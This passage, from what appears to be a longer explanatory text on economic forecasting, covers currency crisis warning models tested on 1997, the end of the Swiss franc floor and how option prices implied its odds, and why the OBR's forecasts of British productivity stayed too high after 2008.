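The rule for choosing thresholds can favour one that misses most pre-crisis months. Suppose one threshold catches 10 per cent of pre-crisis months and wrongly flags 2 per cent of quiet ones, while another catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 20 per cent. Their noise-to-signal ratios are 0.20 and 0.33, so the method selects the first, which misses nine in ten pre-crisis months. Bespalova (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, makes this criticism and two others. A signal counts as correct whether the crisis comes in one month or in 24, which makes the indicator look better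 than it is. And because each country's threshold is a percentile of its own history, every country gets about the same number of signals over the years, however sound its finances.

### Two other models

In 1996, Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose instead used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a crash directly. It multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds up the results, and uses the bell curve to convert the total into a probability. The model therefore uses all predictors at once, and a small change in one shifts the estimate slightly even if it crosses no threshold. In Berg and Pattillo's version, for a country with average values on every predictor, an extra percentage point of overvaluation raises the probability of a crash in a given year by 0.17 percentage points. An extra point on foreign interest rates raises it by about 1 percentage point.

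Frankel and Rose used annual data for more than 100 developing countries. They defined a crash as a fall in the currency of at least 25 per cent that also exceeded the previous year's change by at least 10 percentage points, and they ignored speculative attacks that failed.

Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco asked why some countries suffered more than others in the months after Mexico's crisis of December 1994, rather than trying to forecast the dates of crises. They concluded that a lending boom and an overvalued currency did damage when reserves were low and the economy was otherwise weak. Their equation explained 69 per cent of the differences among 20 countries, but it used seven coefficients.

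### The test of 1997

Berg and Pattillo estimated these three models on data from before the Asian crisis and used them to forecast 1997, as someone could have done just before the crisis. For the signals method, the data had to end in April 1995, because a signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months, and in April 1997 that period had not yet ended for later signals.

They then applied the signals method to the 20 months from May 1995 to December 1996, which gave 460 monthly observations. A crisis followed within 24 months in 122 of these. When any estimated probability above 25 per cent counted as an alarm, the model gave 83 alarms, of which 31 were correct. It therefore caught 25 per cent of the pre-crisis months, and 63 per cent of its alarms were false. With a 50 per cent cutoff, it gave six alarms, five of them correct, and missed the other 117 pre-crisis months.

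This was better than guessing. A crisis followed 37 per cent of alarms and 24 per cent of the months without an alarm, a gap that Berg and Pattillo found statistically significant. But the standard test treats the months as independent, and consecutive months in one country mostly lead up to the same crisis. Each country could supply at most 20 months, so as few as seven countries could account for all 122 of these months, and the evidence is weaker than 460 independent observations would provide.

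The model did somewhat better at ranking countries by the severity of their crises. Its estimated probabilities for 1996 explained 28 per cent of the variation in the actual ranking. Even so, it placed two of the three worst-hit countries near the bottom:

| Country | Rank by severity in 1997 (of 23) | Rank by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 | 16 |
| Korea | 2 | 4 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 18 |
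| Malaysia | 4 | 8 |
| Philippines | 8 | 1 |
| Brazil | 9 | 2 |

The other two models did no better than guessing. The probit forecasts explained a statistically insignificant 11 per cent of the ranking. Under the probit model's own definition, there were no crashes to predict in 1997, because the currencies fell late in the year and the annual figures hardly showed it. The best version of the Sachs model explained 5 per cent. Using revised data for the same 20 countries had already changed its coefficients substantially.

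Tornell later published a variant that did predict 1997 well from the 1994 data, but he had made several small changes to the equation after 1997. The variant performed poorly when Matthieu Bussière and Christian Mulder tried it on the crises of 1998. With so few crises to fit, a researcher can nearly always find an equation that would have predicted the previous ones.

The Asian crisis also lacked most of the usual symptoms of earlier crises, since government budgets were sound and inflation was moderate. Instead, banks and companies were weak, and short-term foreign debts exceeded the reserves available to repay them. None of the three models used the ratio of short-term debt to reserves. Berg and Pattillo report that a five-variable model that includes this ratio gives fairly high warnings for Thailand, Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia. However, economists adopted the ratio mostly because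 of the crises in those countries.

### Why most alarms are false

The share of false alarms is high partly because few months precede a crisis. Suppose that 10 per cent of months do, and that a model catches 60 per cent of these and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 months, 100 precede a crisis and 60 of them trigger an alarm. Of the other 900 months, 180 also trigger one. Only 60 of the 240 alarms, or one in four, are correct.

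The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of a crisis from 10 per cent to 25, while silence lowers it to about 5. In terms of odds, the calculation is short:

odds of a crisis after an alarm = odds beforehand ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

The odds of a crisis are 1 to 9 before an alarm and, with a noise-to-signal ratio of one third, 1 to 3 after it. For an alarm to be right half the time, the ratio would have to be 0.11. The real exchange rate, the best indicator on past data, had a ratio of 0.25.

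The 1997 result looks less favourable under the same formula. The model's ratio in that test was about 0.61, and its alarms were right 37 per cent of the time because crises were unusually common, following 27 per cent of months. If crises had followed only 10 per cent of months, the alarms of a model with the same ratio would have been right about 16 per cent of the time.

Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of acting. If Thailand had faced a one in four chance of losing 8 per cent of its output, a precaution sure to prevent the loss would have been worth up to 2 per cent of output. A government might well decide that raising interest rates or devaluing early costs too much when the alarm is probably false.

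Traders lose less from a false alarm and can tolerate many more of them. At an IMF forum in November 2001, Peter Garber of Deutsche Bank described the bank's "Alarm Clock", a model that forecast currency and interest rate shocks one month ahead in 19 emerging economies. A trader who heeded a false alarm lost a month's extra interest, while one who missed a crash could lose 25 per cent. The bank set the alarm to go off at whatever estimated probability would have earned the most in the past. For a currency fall of 10 per cent or more, that was only about 2.1 per cent. In its first 20 months of live use, from January 2000, the model called 48 such falls and six occurred, so at least seven in eight alarms were false. Garber still thought the performance reasonable, because trading on the calls would have earned roughly as much as it had in tests on past data.

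### Warnings in real time

From 1999, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tracked several warning models in real time, so the forecasts could not be adjusted to fit the outcomes. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one of the two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' currency risk scores. The evidence on the other was unclear. The two short-horizon models, both from the private sector, generally did poorly.

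Credit ratings were not hard to beat, because they gave little warning of the Asian crisis. The rating agency Moody's gave its first warning about any of the affected countries in February 1997, when it assigned Thailand a negative outlook, and it did not start downgrading the others until the middle of the year. Market prices gave little warning either.

Forecasting in real time is also harder because the data are worse. Boonman and colleagues estimated two kinds of warning system for eight Latin American and eastern European countries up to 2009, then tested them on 2010 to 2014. Both systems did worse with the early estimates a forecaster would have had at the time than with the figures available years later. Revisions can be large. In one of their examples, the figure for 2012 was 4.5 when forecasters first estimated it in 2011, 0.2 a year later, and −6.9 by 2015.

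A warning may also change what happens. The alarm will look false if a government heeds it and prevents the crisis, and it may cause the crisis if investors heed it and sell. Berg and Pattillo treat this as a version of the Lucas critique, which holds that estimated relations shift when policy changes because people change their behaviour in response. Bussière (2013), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, accepts the logic but doubts that it matters much in practice, because governments and investors seldom trust these models enough to act on them, and a government that does believe a warning may still leave the painful remedy to its successor. This defence is plausible, but it implies that the models stay accurate only as long as few people use them.

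The signals method has remained in use despite criticism. IMF staff Basu, Chamon and Crowe (2017) used it again in *A Model to Assess the Probabilities of Growth, Fiscal, and Financial Crises*, estimating a separate signals model for each type of crisis. Alonso-Alvarez and Molina's (2023) system for 25 emerging economies also begins by testing indicators one at a time.

### Recessions and the crisis of 2008

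Economists who forecast recessions a year ahead make the opposite mistake, raising few false alarms but missing nearly every recession. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or 12 per cent. In April of the year before, the average private forecast correctly predicted only five of these recessions and raised eight false alarms. By October of the recession year, forecasters had recognized 118 of the 153, with 33 false alarms.

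| Forecast made in | Recessions missed (of 153) | Average forecast error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | −5.9 |
| October, year before | 139 | −4.8 |
| April, same year | 69 | −2.0 |
| October, same year | 35 | −0.4 |

The IMF's own forecasts were nearly identical, with 147 recessions missed at the earliest date.

This is partly because forecasters publish a single figure for growth, which is roughly an average over possible outcomes. If growth is 3 per cent in ordinary years and −2 per cent in recessions, that average falls below zero only when the probability of a recession passes 60 per cent. Even a 40 per cent chance would lower the forecast to 1 per cent, but the average forecast in the April before a recession year was still about 3 per cent. Forecasters lowered their figures over the following months, but in small steps and too slowly.

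An and his co-authors suggest that forecasters may lack either the information to predict a recession or the incentive, since being wrong alone may hurt their reputations more than being right would help. They somewhat favour the information explanation, because forecasters also underestimate booms, when pessimism brings no obvious reward. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis hardly changed the results.

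Explaining the 2008 global financial crisis afterwards was an easier test than forecasting it, because the date was already known. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) asked only whether conditions in 2006 or earlier could explain which of 107 countries suffered most. They measured severity by combining the changes during 2008 in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates, and they tried more than sixty possible causes, including bank regulation, credit growth, house prices and foreign reserves. Only the size of the earlier rise in share prices predicted severity robustly, which is a weak result given how many causes they tried.

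Rose and Spiegel offer three possible reasons. The causes may have differed from country to country, a single global shock may have hit countries in ways unrelated to their weaknesses, or the crisis may have spread from the United States through links that their model leaves out. In any of these cases, a warning system that must also predict the date is unlikely to work well.

Bussière objects that their measure mixes very different events. He took a currency model he had published with Mulder in 1999 and applied it unchanged to emerging and new European Union economies between September and December 2008. Its three predictors are the trade and income balance with the rest of the world, overvaluation, and short-term debt relative to reserves. Countries that looked weak on these suffered the strongest pressure on their currencies, although the model underestimated Malaysia's troubles and overestimated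 those of Turkey and Hungary. Because the model was built well before the crisis, this is evidence that the lesson of 1997 carried over to 2008. But the result concerns only which countries suffered once a global panic had begun, and the model gives no warning of the panic.

### Six conditions for forecasting a break

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, set out what a forecaster needs in order to see a break coming:

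1. The break is predictable, which requires causes that come before it.
2. Information about those causes exists.
3. The forecaster has that information when making the forecast.
4. The forecasting model uses it.
5. There is a workable way to choose the right model.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, with a reliable margin of error.

They illustrate these with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Nobody had the information to forecast the undersea earthquake that caused it. Sensors could have warned of the wave after the earthquake, but at the time only the Pacific had them. Where sensors exist, physical models can predict the time and place of impact quite precisely.

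Currency crises partly meet the first condition. According to the IMF (2009), nearly all crises combine an underlying weakness, such as a credit bubble or too much short-term foreign debt, with a trigger that can be almost any event. The weakness builds up over years and is in principle predictable, but the trigger may not be.

The second condition holds fairly well because information about the weakness often exists, but it reaches forecasters late or in poor quality. When Berg and Pattillo wrote in 2000, most countries lacked accurate and complete figures on private short-term foreign debt. The fourth condition failed outright in 1997 because the models did not include the ratio of this debt to reserves. Castle and her co-authors are more optimistic about the fifth, the choice of model, than the record of currency models warrants. They consider it one of the least questionable steps now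 that software can search systematically through many candidates. But Tornell's small changes to one equation turned failure into success for 1997, and that success lasted less than a year.

Whether the sixth condition is met depends on what the forecasts are used for. The better models helped a little in ranking countries by risk, which is enough to decide which countries to examine more closely, but no model predicted the timing of crises reliably enough to act on.

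Castle and colleagues also note that the cause of a break may lie outside the data economists normally use. In Britain, the Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, which changed how much money people wanted to hold. Anyone following the legislation could have expected some change that past prices and incomes would not have revealed. They suggest searching more widely, including in laws, politics, technology and internet search data, though they have no clear-cut economic example of a break forecast in advance. Because attempts to forecast breaks are still likely to fail, they advise keeping a robust forecast ready as well.

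## The Swiss franc floor, 2011 to 2015

On 15 January 2015 the Swiss National Bank dropped a promise that had kept the euro at 1.20 francs or more for over three years. The bank kept the decision secret until the announcement. But investors had traded options on the franc throughout those years, and economists have used the option prices to estimate how likely the change seemed. Their estimates for the final weeks before it range from about 20 to about 50 per cent.

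### The promise and how it ended

In the summer of 2011 the euro area's debt crisis drove investors into francs, which they regard as a safe currency. A stronger franc hurts Swiss exporters and lowers import prices, and the Swiss National Bank feared deflation, a lasting fall in prices. With its interest rate already at zero, the bank announced on 6 September that it would no longer tolerate an exchange rate below 1.20 francs per euro and would buy unlimited quantities of foreign currency to enforce this. The franc immediately fell by about 8 per cent, according to Reuters' *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc* (2011).

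A promise to hold a currency down is easier to keep than one to hold it up. A government that supports a weak currency spends its foreign reserves and can run out, whereas the Swiss National Bank bought foreign currency with francs, which it can create without limit. A crisis model that looks for falling reserves would have given no warning, because the bank's reserves were growing. But a bank with a huge stock of euros loses heavily if the franc later rises. Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind (2015), in *Did Markets Anticipate the Removal of the Swiss Franc Cap?*, note that persistent losses could eventually make investors doubt the promise.

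The bank repeated its promise to defend the floor almost to the end. Mirkov and his co-authors count 14 speeches in which its chairmen pledged to do so with "utmost determination" or similarly strong words, the last on 18 December 2014. On 12 January 2015 the vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said that the floor "must remain the cornerstone of our monetary policy" (Funke, Loermann and Moessner, *The discontinuation of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015*, 2017).

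Three days later, at 10:30 in Zurich, the bank abandoned the floor. The franc rose by over 30 per cent within minutes, according to trading data in Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018). FX Markets' *Currency manager calls for Swiss franc liquidity inquest* reports that it rose by 40 per cent within half an hour, then lost most of the gain. Danielsson (2015) calculates in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* that the franc rose by 16 per cent from one daily rate to the next. That put the euro at about 1.03 francs.

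The bank's chairman, Thomas Jordan, explained the decision to shareholders in April in *The Swiss National Bank's monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum* (Jordan, 2015). He said the board still thought the floor sustainable in mid-December. Then Russia's economic crisis worsened, and the bank had to buy very large amounts of foreign currency. In early January the euro weakened again because investors expected easier monetary policy in the euro area. The board concluded that it could hold 1.20 only by buying foreign currency permanently and in rapidly growing amounts, which might have taken the bank's balance sheet to several times Switzerland's annual output. It then ended the floor at once because delay would have encouraged speculation.

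Jordan also said that anyone leaving such a policy has "to take the market by surprise", as quoted in Jermann's *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor* (2016). This makes official reassurance nearly useless for dating a break, because a central bank will promise to defend its floor whether it plans to keep the floor or is about to drop it. Danthine said afterwards that the end of the floor had been "absolutely certain", according to *SNB's Danthine*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net. Even if he was right, an investor who knew this in 2013 would not have known whether to expect it in months or years.

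### The peso problem

The exchange rate's past movements gave little sign of the jump. This is an example of the peso problem, in which prices allow for a rare event that past data do not contain. The name comes from Mexico, which kept the peso fixed to the dollar for more than twenty years while Mexican bank deposits paid much higher interest than American ones. The difference looked like a riskless profit until 1976, when the peso fell by 46 per cent.

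Suppose investors thought a fall of this size had a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year. Their expected loss was then 2.3 per cent a year, so they needed about 2.3 points of extra interest to hold pesos. The chance of twenty years without a devaluation was 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent, so a researcher could easily have had two decades of data in which the extra interest seemed to compensate for nothing.

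Danielsson shows that the standard models banks use to measure risk underestimate it after a calm period, because they estimate the chance of a large loss from recent price movements. He gave them the 1,000 trading days before the announcement, and the floor was in place for about 850 of those days. One model implied that a jump as large as the one that followed happens once in 2.1 million years, and for two others the probability was too small to compute. Extreme value theory, which is designed for rare, large moves, gave the most reasonable answer, once a century. Afterwards the models overestimated risk, because the jump raised their estimates of further large moves even though it had already closed the gap between 1.20 and the rate the market would have set.

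Rolling windows help after a break, but they would have made matters worse before this one, because a two-year window would have covered only a calm period. The no-change forecast was no safer, even though its root mean squared error a month ahead was only about 0.76 per cent in the two and a half years before the announcement, according to Funke and his co-authors.

### From option prices to a probability

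Option prices had to allow for a jump, because some options would pay out only if the floor broke. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a euro on a certain date at a set price, called the strike. A put with a strike of 1.16 francs pays 0.06 francs if the euro ends at 1.10, and nothing if the euro ends above 1.16. If the floor held until that date, every put with a strike below 1.20 would end up worthless, so anyone who bought one was insuring against a break or betting on it.

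Two such puts are enough for a rough probability. Over the life of the floor, Jermann reports, three-month puts with an average strike of 1.196 cost 0.0048 francs on average, and those with an average strike of 1.164 cost 0.0021. Buying the dearer put and selling the cheaper one costs 0.0027. The pair pays 0.032 if the euro ends below 1.164, nothing if it ends above 1.196, and something in between otherwise. Dividing 0.0027 by 0.032 gives 8 per cent, which is roughly the chance that the euro ends below the middle of that range. More generally, leaving interest aside,

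chance of ending below K ≈ [put price at strike K + h − put price at strike K − h] ÷ 2h

Repeating this at every strike gives the whole distribution of future rates that the prices imply, a method from a 1978 paper by Breeden and Litzenberger.

Dealers quote prices for only a few strikes, and the studies of the franc had between three and seven per maturity. Clarus' *FX Options and the SNB* reports that only 17 per cent of the option volume in its trading data had a strike below 1.20. Economists therefore have to fill the gaps with an assumed curve or a model, and their choice can matter more than the data. Suppose a put with a strike of 1.20 costs 0.008 francs. That price is fair if there is a 40 per cent chance of the euro slipping to 1.18 (0.40 × 0.02), but also if there is a 5 per cent chance of a collapse to 1.04 (0.05 × 0.16). Only a put with a lower strike can distinguish the two cases.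 A put with a strike of 1.16 would be worthless in the first case and worth 0.006 francs in the second.

The probability also contains a charge for risk. People pay more for fire insurance than the average claim, because the money arrives when they need it most. Suppose the true chance of a break is 10 per cent, and investors value a franc received after a break 1.5 times as much as a franc received otherwise. The option-implied probability is then

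(0.10 × 1.5) ÷ (0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 1) = 14 per cent

Mirkov and his co-authors expect an effect in this direction for the franc because it is a safe haven. Funke and his co-authors estimated distributions with and without the charge for risk and found a negligible difference for reasonable attitudes to risk. They also cite evidence that the charge is small on average in currency markets. An average taken mostly from ordinary times may understate what people pay to insure against a rare jump, which is the peso problem again. Still, for the charge alone to make a true 20 per cent chance of a break look like 50 per cent, investors would have to value francs after a break four times as highly as francs if the floor held, which seems too much.

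### Why the estimates differ

The charge for risk cannot explain the disagreement between the studies, because it is present in all of their estimates. The table shows their probabilities that the floor would break within three months:

| | Mid-2012 | 2013 to mid-2014 | Final weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jermann | about 10% | falling to 5% | about 20% |
| Hertrich and Zimmermann | up to 50% | 0–30% | about 50% |
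| Funke and colleagues | close to 50% | 15–35% | 45–50% |

In Jermann's two-regime model, the floor either survives each half-week or ends for good, and if it ends, the euro moves to the rate it would have had without the floor. For each day, he estimated the survival probability, the no-floor rate and its volatility by finding the values that best fit the actual exchange rate and four option prices. The estimated probability that the floor would survive another three months reached 95 per cent in August 2014.

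Hertrich and Zimmermann (2015), in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*, instead assumed that the bank would lower the floor and successfully defend the new level. They used the price of a put to estimate that level, which was about 1.15 towards the end, and then the chance of the euro falling below 1.20. A small fall has to be more likely than a large one to justify the same put price, as in the example of 1.18 and 1.04. This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. The bank did remove the floor completely, as Jermann had assumed. But his estimate of the hidden rate mostly stayed close to 1.20 after late 2012, so his model did not predict the size of the jump either.

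Funke and his co-authors drew a smooth curve through the option quotes, without modelling the floor, and measured how much of the resulting distribution lay below 1.20. When the euro trades at 1.201, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the current rate has nearly half its weight below 1.20, whatever traders think of the central bank. A straight-line fit to the exchange rate explains between 83 and 94 per cent of the variation in their probabilities, depending on the maturity. Their figure of nearly 50 per cent therefore largely reflects how close the euro was to the floor.

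Mirkov and his co-authors concluded from similar quotes that, on the contrary, the options market had not anticipated the break. Just before the announcement, the distribution was almost symmetrical around the current rate and much narrower than in earlier periods of stress. They also found that the range containing the middle 80 per cent of outcomes narrowed by 0.004 to 0.0055 francs, about a tenth of its December 2014 width, on days when a chairman promised "utmost determination". Traders apparently gave some weight to these reassurances, even though the reassurances contained little information about when the floor would end.

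Their other evidence comes from dealers' quotes. A dealer who fears a sudden jump widens the gap between buying and selling prices to cover the risk. Mirkov and his co-authors averaged this gap across eleven currencies against the franc, leaving out the euro because the central bank was trading in that market. The gap was normal for the time of year until the announcement, then surged. Five-minute data on other currency pairs show the same pattern. They conclude that dealers "did not place a significant probability on the cap removal".

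This is good evidence that the date did not leak, but much weaker evidence about the odds over three months. Even a 50 per cent chance, spread evenly over 63 trading days, is only about 1.1 per cent a day, and a 20 per cent chance is 0.35 per cent. Dealers can change their quotes within seconds, so they had little reason to widen them on an ordinary morning.

### How much one break can settle

If two methods seem equally trustworthy and one gives a 50 per cent chance of a break while the other gives 20, a break shifts the odds to 2.5 to 1 in favour of the method with the higher figure. In mid-2012 the higher estimates were also near 50 per cent and Jermann's was about 10, but the floor held, which favours Jermann's method by 1.8 to 1. Together, the two episodes leave the odds at about 1.4 to 1 for the higher estimates, which is close to no evidence. Reaching 20 to 1 would take around fifteen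 independent episodes in which the methods disagreed as much as they did when the floor ended.

The years when the floor held are more informative. It lasted thirteen complete three-month periods and broke in the fourteenth. If the chance of a break had been 25 per cent in each period, the middle of the range that Funke and his co-authors found for 2013 and most of 2014, the floor would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting that long. At 15 per cent, which is closer to Jermann's figures, it would have had a 12 per cent chance, and at the 8 per cent from the rough calculation with two puts, a 34 per cent chance. The high estimates therefore look too high for the period as a whole, although they could have been right for the last few weeks.

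Jermann also tested his model on a referendum. On 30 November 2014 the Swiss voted on whether their central bank should hold 20 per cent of its assets in gold and never sell any, which would have made the floor very hard to keep. Jermann assumed that the floor would certainly end after a Yes and certainly survive after a No, so its survival probability equalled the chance of a No. That probability fell from 95 per cent in early August to about 75 in mid-October, shortly before a poll gave Yes a narrow lead, and returned to about 90 by late November. Voters rejected the proposal, as the model had forecast. But the model had also given the floor the same 90 per cent chance of lasting another three months, and the floor ended within seven weeks.

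Funke and his co-authors tested their break probabilities out of sample by adding them to a model that forecasts the exchange rate. One month ahead, the model's root mean squared error was 0.78 per cent, slightly worse than the no-change forecast's 0.76. Three months ahead, it was 1.18 against 0.94. The model passed a test for extra information, similar in purpose to Clark and West's, at one month but not at three. These results come from about 680 daily forecasts that end on 14 January 2015, the day before the break. If the test had run for one more month and each of the extra 22 forecasts had missed by 12 per cent, the no-change forecast's error over the whole period would have risen from 0.76 to more than 2. The ranking of the two methods would then have depended almost entirely on how well each forecast the break.

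All three sets of estimates showed the risk rising in the second half of 2014. The methods use the same kind of data but make different assumptions, so the direction of the change is more reliable than any of the levels. An exporter could reasonably have bought more insurance that autumn without deciding whether the chance was 20 per cent or 50. Waiting for a clearer signal would have been costly, because trading in franc options practically halted once the floor was gone, according to a Bank of England paper summarized in niepelt.ch's *How Derivatives Markets Responded to the De-Pegging of the Swiss Franc*.

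## British productivity after 2008

British forecasters took about nine years to accept the break in their country's productivity, whereas the end of the Swiss franc floor was obvious within minutes. Growth in output per hour worked, the usual measure of productivity, slowed during the 2008 financial crisis and never returned to its old pace. For years, official forecasters treated this level shift in the growth rate as a temporary dip.

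The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body, has prepared those forecasts since 2010. It publishes them twice a year, looking five years ahead, and the government checks them against its own limits on borrowing and debt. Lower productivity means less output and less tax revenue, so a small downgrade to the forecast can push a chancellor to raise taxes or cut spending.

### A recovery that kept moving

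In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) plot the OBR's productivity forecasts since 2010 against the outcomes. The forecasts were persistently too high, as if growth were always about to return to its pre-crisis rate.

In 2017 Robert Chote, then the OBR's chairman, said the OBR had assumed that whatever was depressing productivity "would fade as it receded further into the past", according to a news article archived by News Sniffer. He conceded that such explanations become less convincing as the slump goes on. The assumption was reasonable at first, because a temporary slump and a lasting slowdown both begin with a few years of weak growth. But with recovery due "within a few years", forecasters could keep blaming weak figures on the crisis.

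In March 2017 the OBR still expected trend productivity growth, meaning growth with temporary ups and downs removed, to reach 1.8 per cent in 2021. That November it gave more weight to growth since the crisis and cut the final year of its forecast by 0.6 points, to 1.2 per cent. According to Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025), this was the largest single cut it had made. Although the expected recovery was now later, OBR (2018) kept a long-run assumption that growth would rise to 2.0 per cent a year from 2030–31, and put this in the context of two and a half centuries of rises and falls in British productivity growth.

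In March 2025 the OBR acknowledged in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. It published one scenario in which the recent weakness lasted throughout the forecast and another in which it was entirely cyclical. That November it cut expected productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, and said that rebounds from the pandemic and the energy price crisis had "not materialised", according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). Forecast growth now rises from 0.7 per cent in 2026 to 1.0 per cent in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. The Resolution Foundation puts actual growth since the pandemic at 0.1 per cent, so even the lowered forecast assumes a recovery.

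*Navigating in the fog*, by the think tank IPPR, called this cut premature and estimated that a change in the forecast could open a hole in the public finances of anything from nothing to £44 billion. Because the effect could be so large, it argued for waiting for strong evidence. But optimistic forecasts carry fiscal risks too. In July 2025 the OBR had reported that its five-year growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high and that its borrowing forecasts had been too low by up to 3.1 per cent of GDP, according to City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy*.

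The OBR lowered its growth forecast again in October 2026 (Alencar, 2026, *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise*). It calculated that a new shock, the conflict in the Middle East, had cut the government's margin against its borrowing limits by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion in 2029–30 (Investment Week, 2026, *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock*).

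The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2017) calls its forecast misses "differences" rather than "errors" because in many cases nobody could have avoided them. That is fair for misses caused by a pandemic or a war, but less convincing for a long run of misses in the same direction, which a forecaster can notice and correct.

### Why the misses fall on one side

A simple equation reproduces the pattern. Let y be the latest value of a series, here productivity growth, and m its estimated average. A model that closes a share a of the gap each period gives

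forecast change = a(m − y)

If the true average has moved to m*, growth now heads for m* instead, and with a random shock ε

actual change = a(m* − y) + ε

Subtracting the first from the second gives a forecast error of a(m* − m) + ε. The latest value y cancels out, so giving the model new data every six months does not help. In the example from the first section, a is 0.5 and average growth falls from 2 per cent to 1, so forecasts are half a point too high on average.

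Forecasts further ahead have larger expected errors, because the model has more time to move towards the wrong average. The expected error h periods ahead is (m* − m) × [1 − (1 − a)^h]. In the example, it is 0.5 points one period ahead, 0.75 at two and 0.94 at four, and it approaches 1 point. Errors in growth also add up in the level of productivity. If forecast growth is 1 point a year too high for five years, the forecast level ends up about 5 per cent too high, and the forecast tax base is too high by roughly the same proportion.

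Castle and her co-authors call their equation only a small replica of the OBR's system, which combines manual adjustments with a large model that the Treasury first built in the 1970s. Chote's explanation suggests that the pull towards the old average came at least as much from the forecasters' judgement as from the equations, though the arithmetic is the same either way.

### Correcting for the last error

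The oldest remedy is to add the model's latest error to its next forecast, which economists call intercept correction. Write b for the systematic miss, a(m* − m). The last error was b plus last period's shock, and the next will be b plus the next shock. Once the correction is in place the miss is

(b + ε(t)) − (b + ε(t−1)) = ε(t) − ε(t−1)

The correction removes the bias but adds a past shock to the forecast. If shocks are independent with variance σ², the variance of the forecast error doubles to 2σ². Without the correction, the mean squared error is b² + σ², where b is the bias, so correcting lowers the mean squared error only if the bias is larger than a typical shock.

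The first section's example, with shocks of half a point, is exactly on that line. After the break, the equation's root mean squared error is 0.71 with or without the correction. If average growth had fallen by 2 points instead of 1, the error would be 1.12 without the correction and 0.71 with it. If growth had not fallen at all, the error would be 0.50 without the correction and 0.71 with it, so correcting when there has been no break makes the error 41 per cent larger.

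Differencing gets to the same place by another route. The old model says that the next value is am + (1 − a)y, plus a shock. Subtracting last period's version of this equation from the current one makes m disappear:

next value = y(t) + (1 − a)[y(t) − y(t−1)]

A forecast that leaves out m cannot move towards a wrong value of m. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) show in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that, one step ahead, leaving out m is the same as adding the last error to the forecast. They interpret this as replacing the old averages, estimated over decades, with the most recent observations.

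That reading suggests a compromise, which is to correct by the mean of the last few errors. With r errors in the mean, the forecast error variance is σ²(1 + 1/r). When r is 4, the example's error settles at 0.56 instead of 0.71, but the correction takes four periods of misses to complete. Averaging over the whole sample roughly restores the original model.

Castle, Clements and Hendry tried these devices on two British series around the recession of 2008. The table shows root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for forecasts one step ahead. The top row is a vector autoregression, a type of model that Meese and Rogoff also tried on exchange rates.

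| Method | Annual GDP growth, 2008–11 | Unemployment rate, 2009–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| Same model, differenced | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| No-change forecast | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Smoothed over two periods | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| Smoothed over four periods | 1.80 | 1.03 |

GDP growth shifted sharply, and differencing nearly halved the model's error. The lowest error, 0.98, came from a simpler model that forecast growth from past growth and added its own last forecast error. Smoothing over four quarters worked poorly because growth was falling faster than the average could follow.

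The relation that governs unemployment did not shift, so differencing the plain model made its forecast errors 22 per cent larger. Six yearly forecasts are weak evidence by themselves, but the larger errors are what the algebra predicts. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, robust devices forecast more accurately than the plain models.

After 2008, output fell by 6 per cent, while unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 per cent. In the recession of 1991–92, a 2 per cent fall in output had taken unemployment from 7 to 10 per cent. Firms after 2008 were therefore producing much less with nearly as many workers, which helps explain how the productivity problem began.

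### Two years of data against the OBR

The choice of how much to smooth matters far more over five years than one quarter ahead, because any error in the estimated growth rate is repeated every quarter. Suppose quarterly growth varies randomly around its average by half a percentage point. Projecting the latest quarter's growth forward for 20 quarters will miss the level of productivity by about 10 per cent. Projecting the average of the last eight quarters reduces the error to about 4 per cent. A forecaster who ignores the quarterly fluctuations but overestimates average growth by 1 percentage point a year will miss by about 5.5 per cent. On these numbers, averaging two years of data is more accurate than relying on that mistaken estimate, but projecting a single quarter is less accurate.

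Castle, Hendry and Martinez compared the OBR's forecasts with a smoothed random walk, which works on this principle and averages over the previous two years. They gave it only the data available at the time of each forecast. From 2010 to early 2020, it was clearly more accurate than the OBR for forecasts about five or more quarters ahead. When the record is extended to the third quarter of 2025, the two are about equally accurate up to roughly ten quarters ahead, and beyond that the OBR is increasingly less accurate. The advantage now starts later probably because lockdowns made measured productivity jump up and down, and those jumps fed into the two-year average.

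Martinez, Castle and Hendry introduced the method in 2022 and tested it on British productivity and the yield of ten-year US Treasury bonds. Professional forecasters had persistently missed both, and the smoothed forecasts had much smaller errors in each case.

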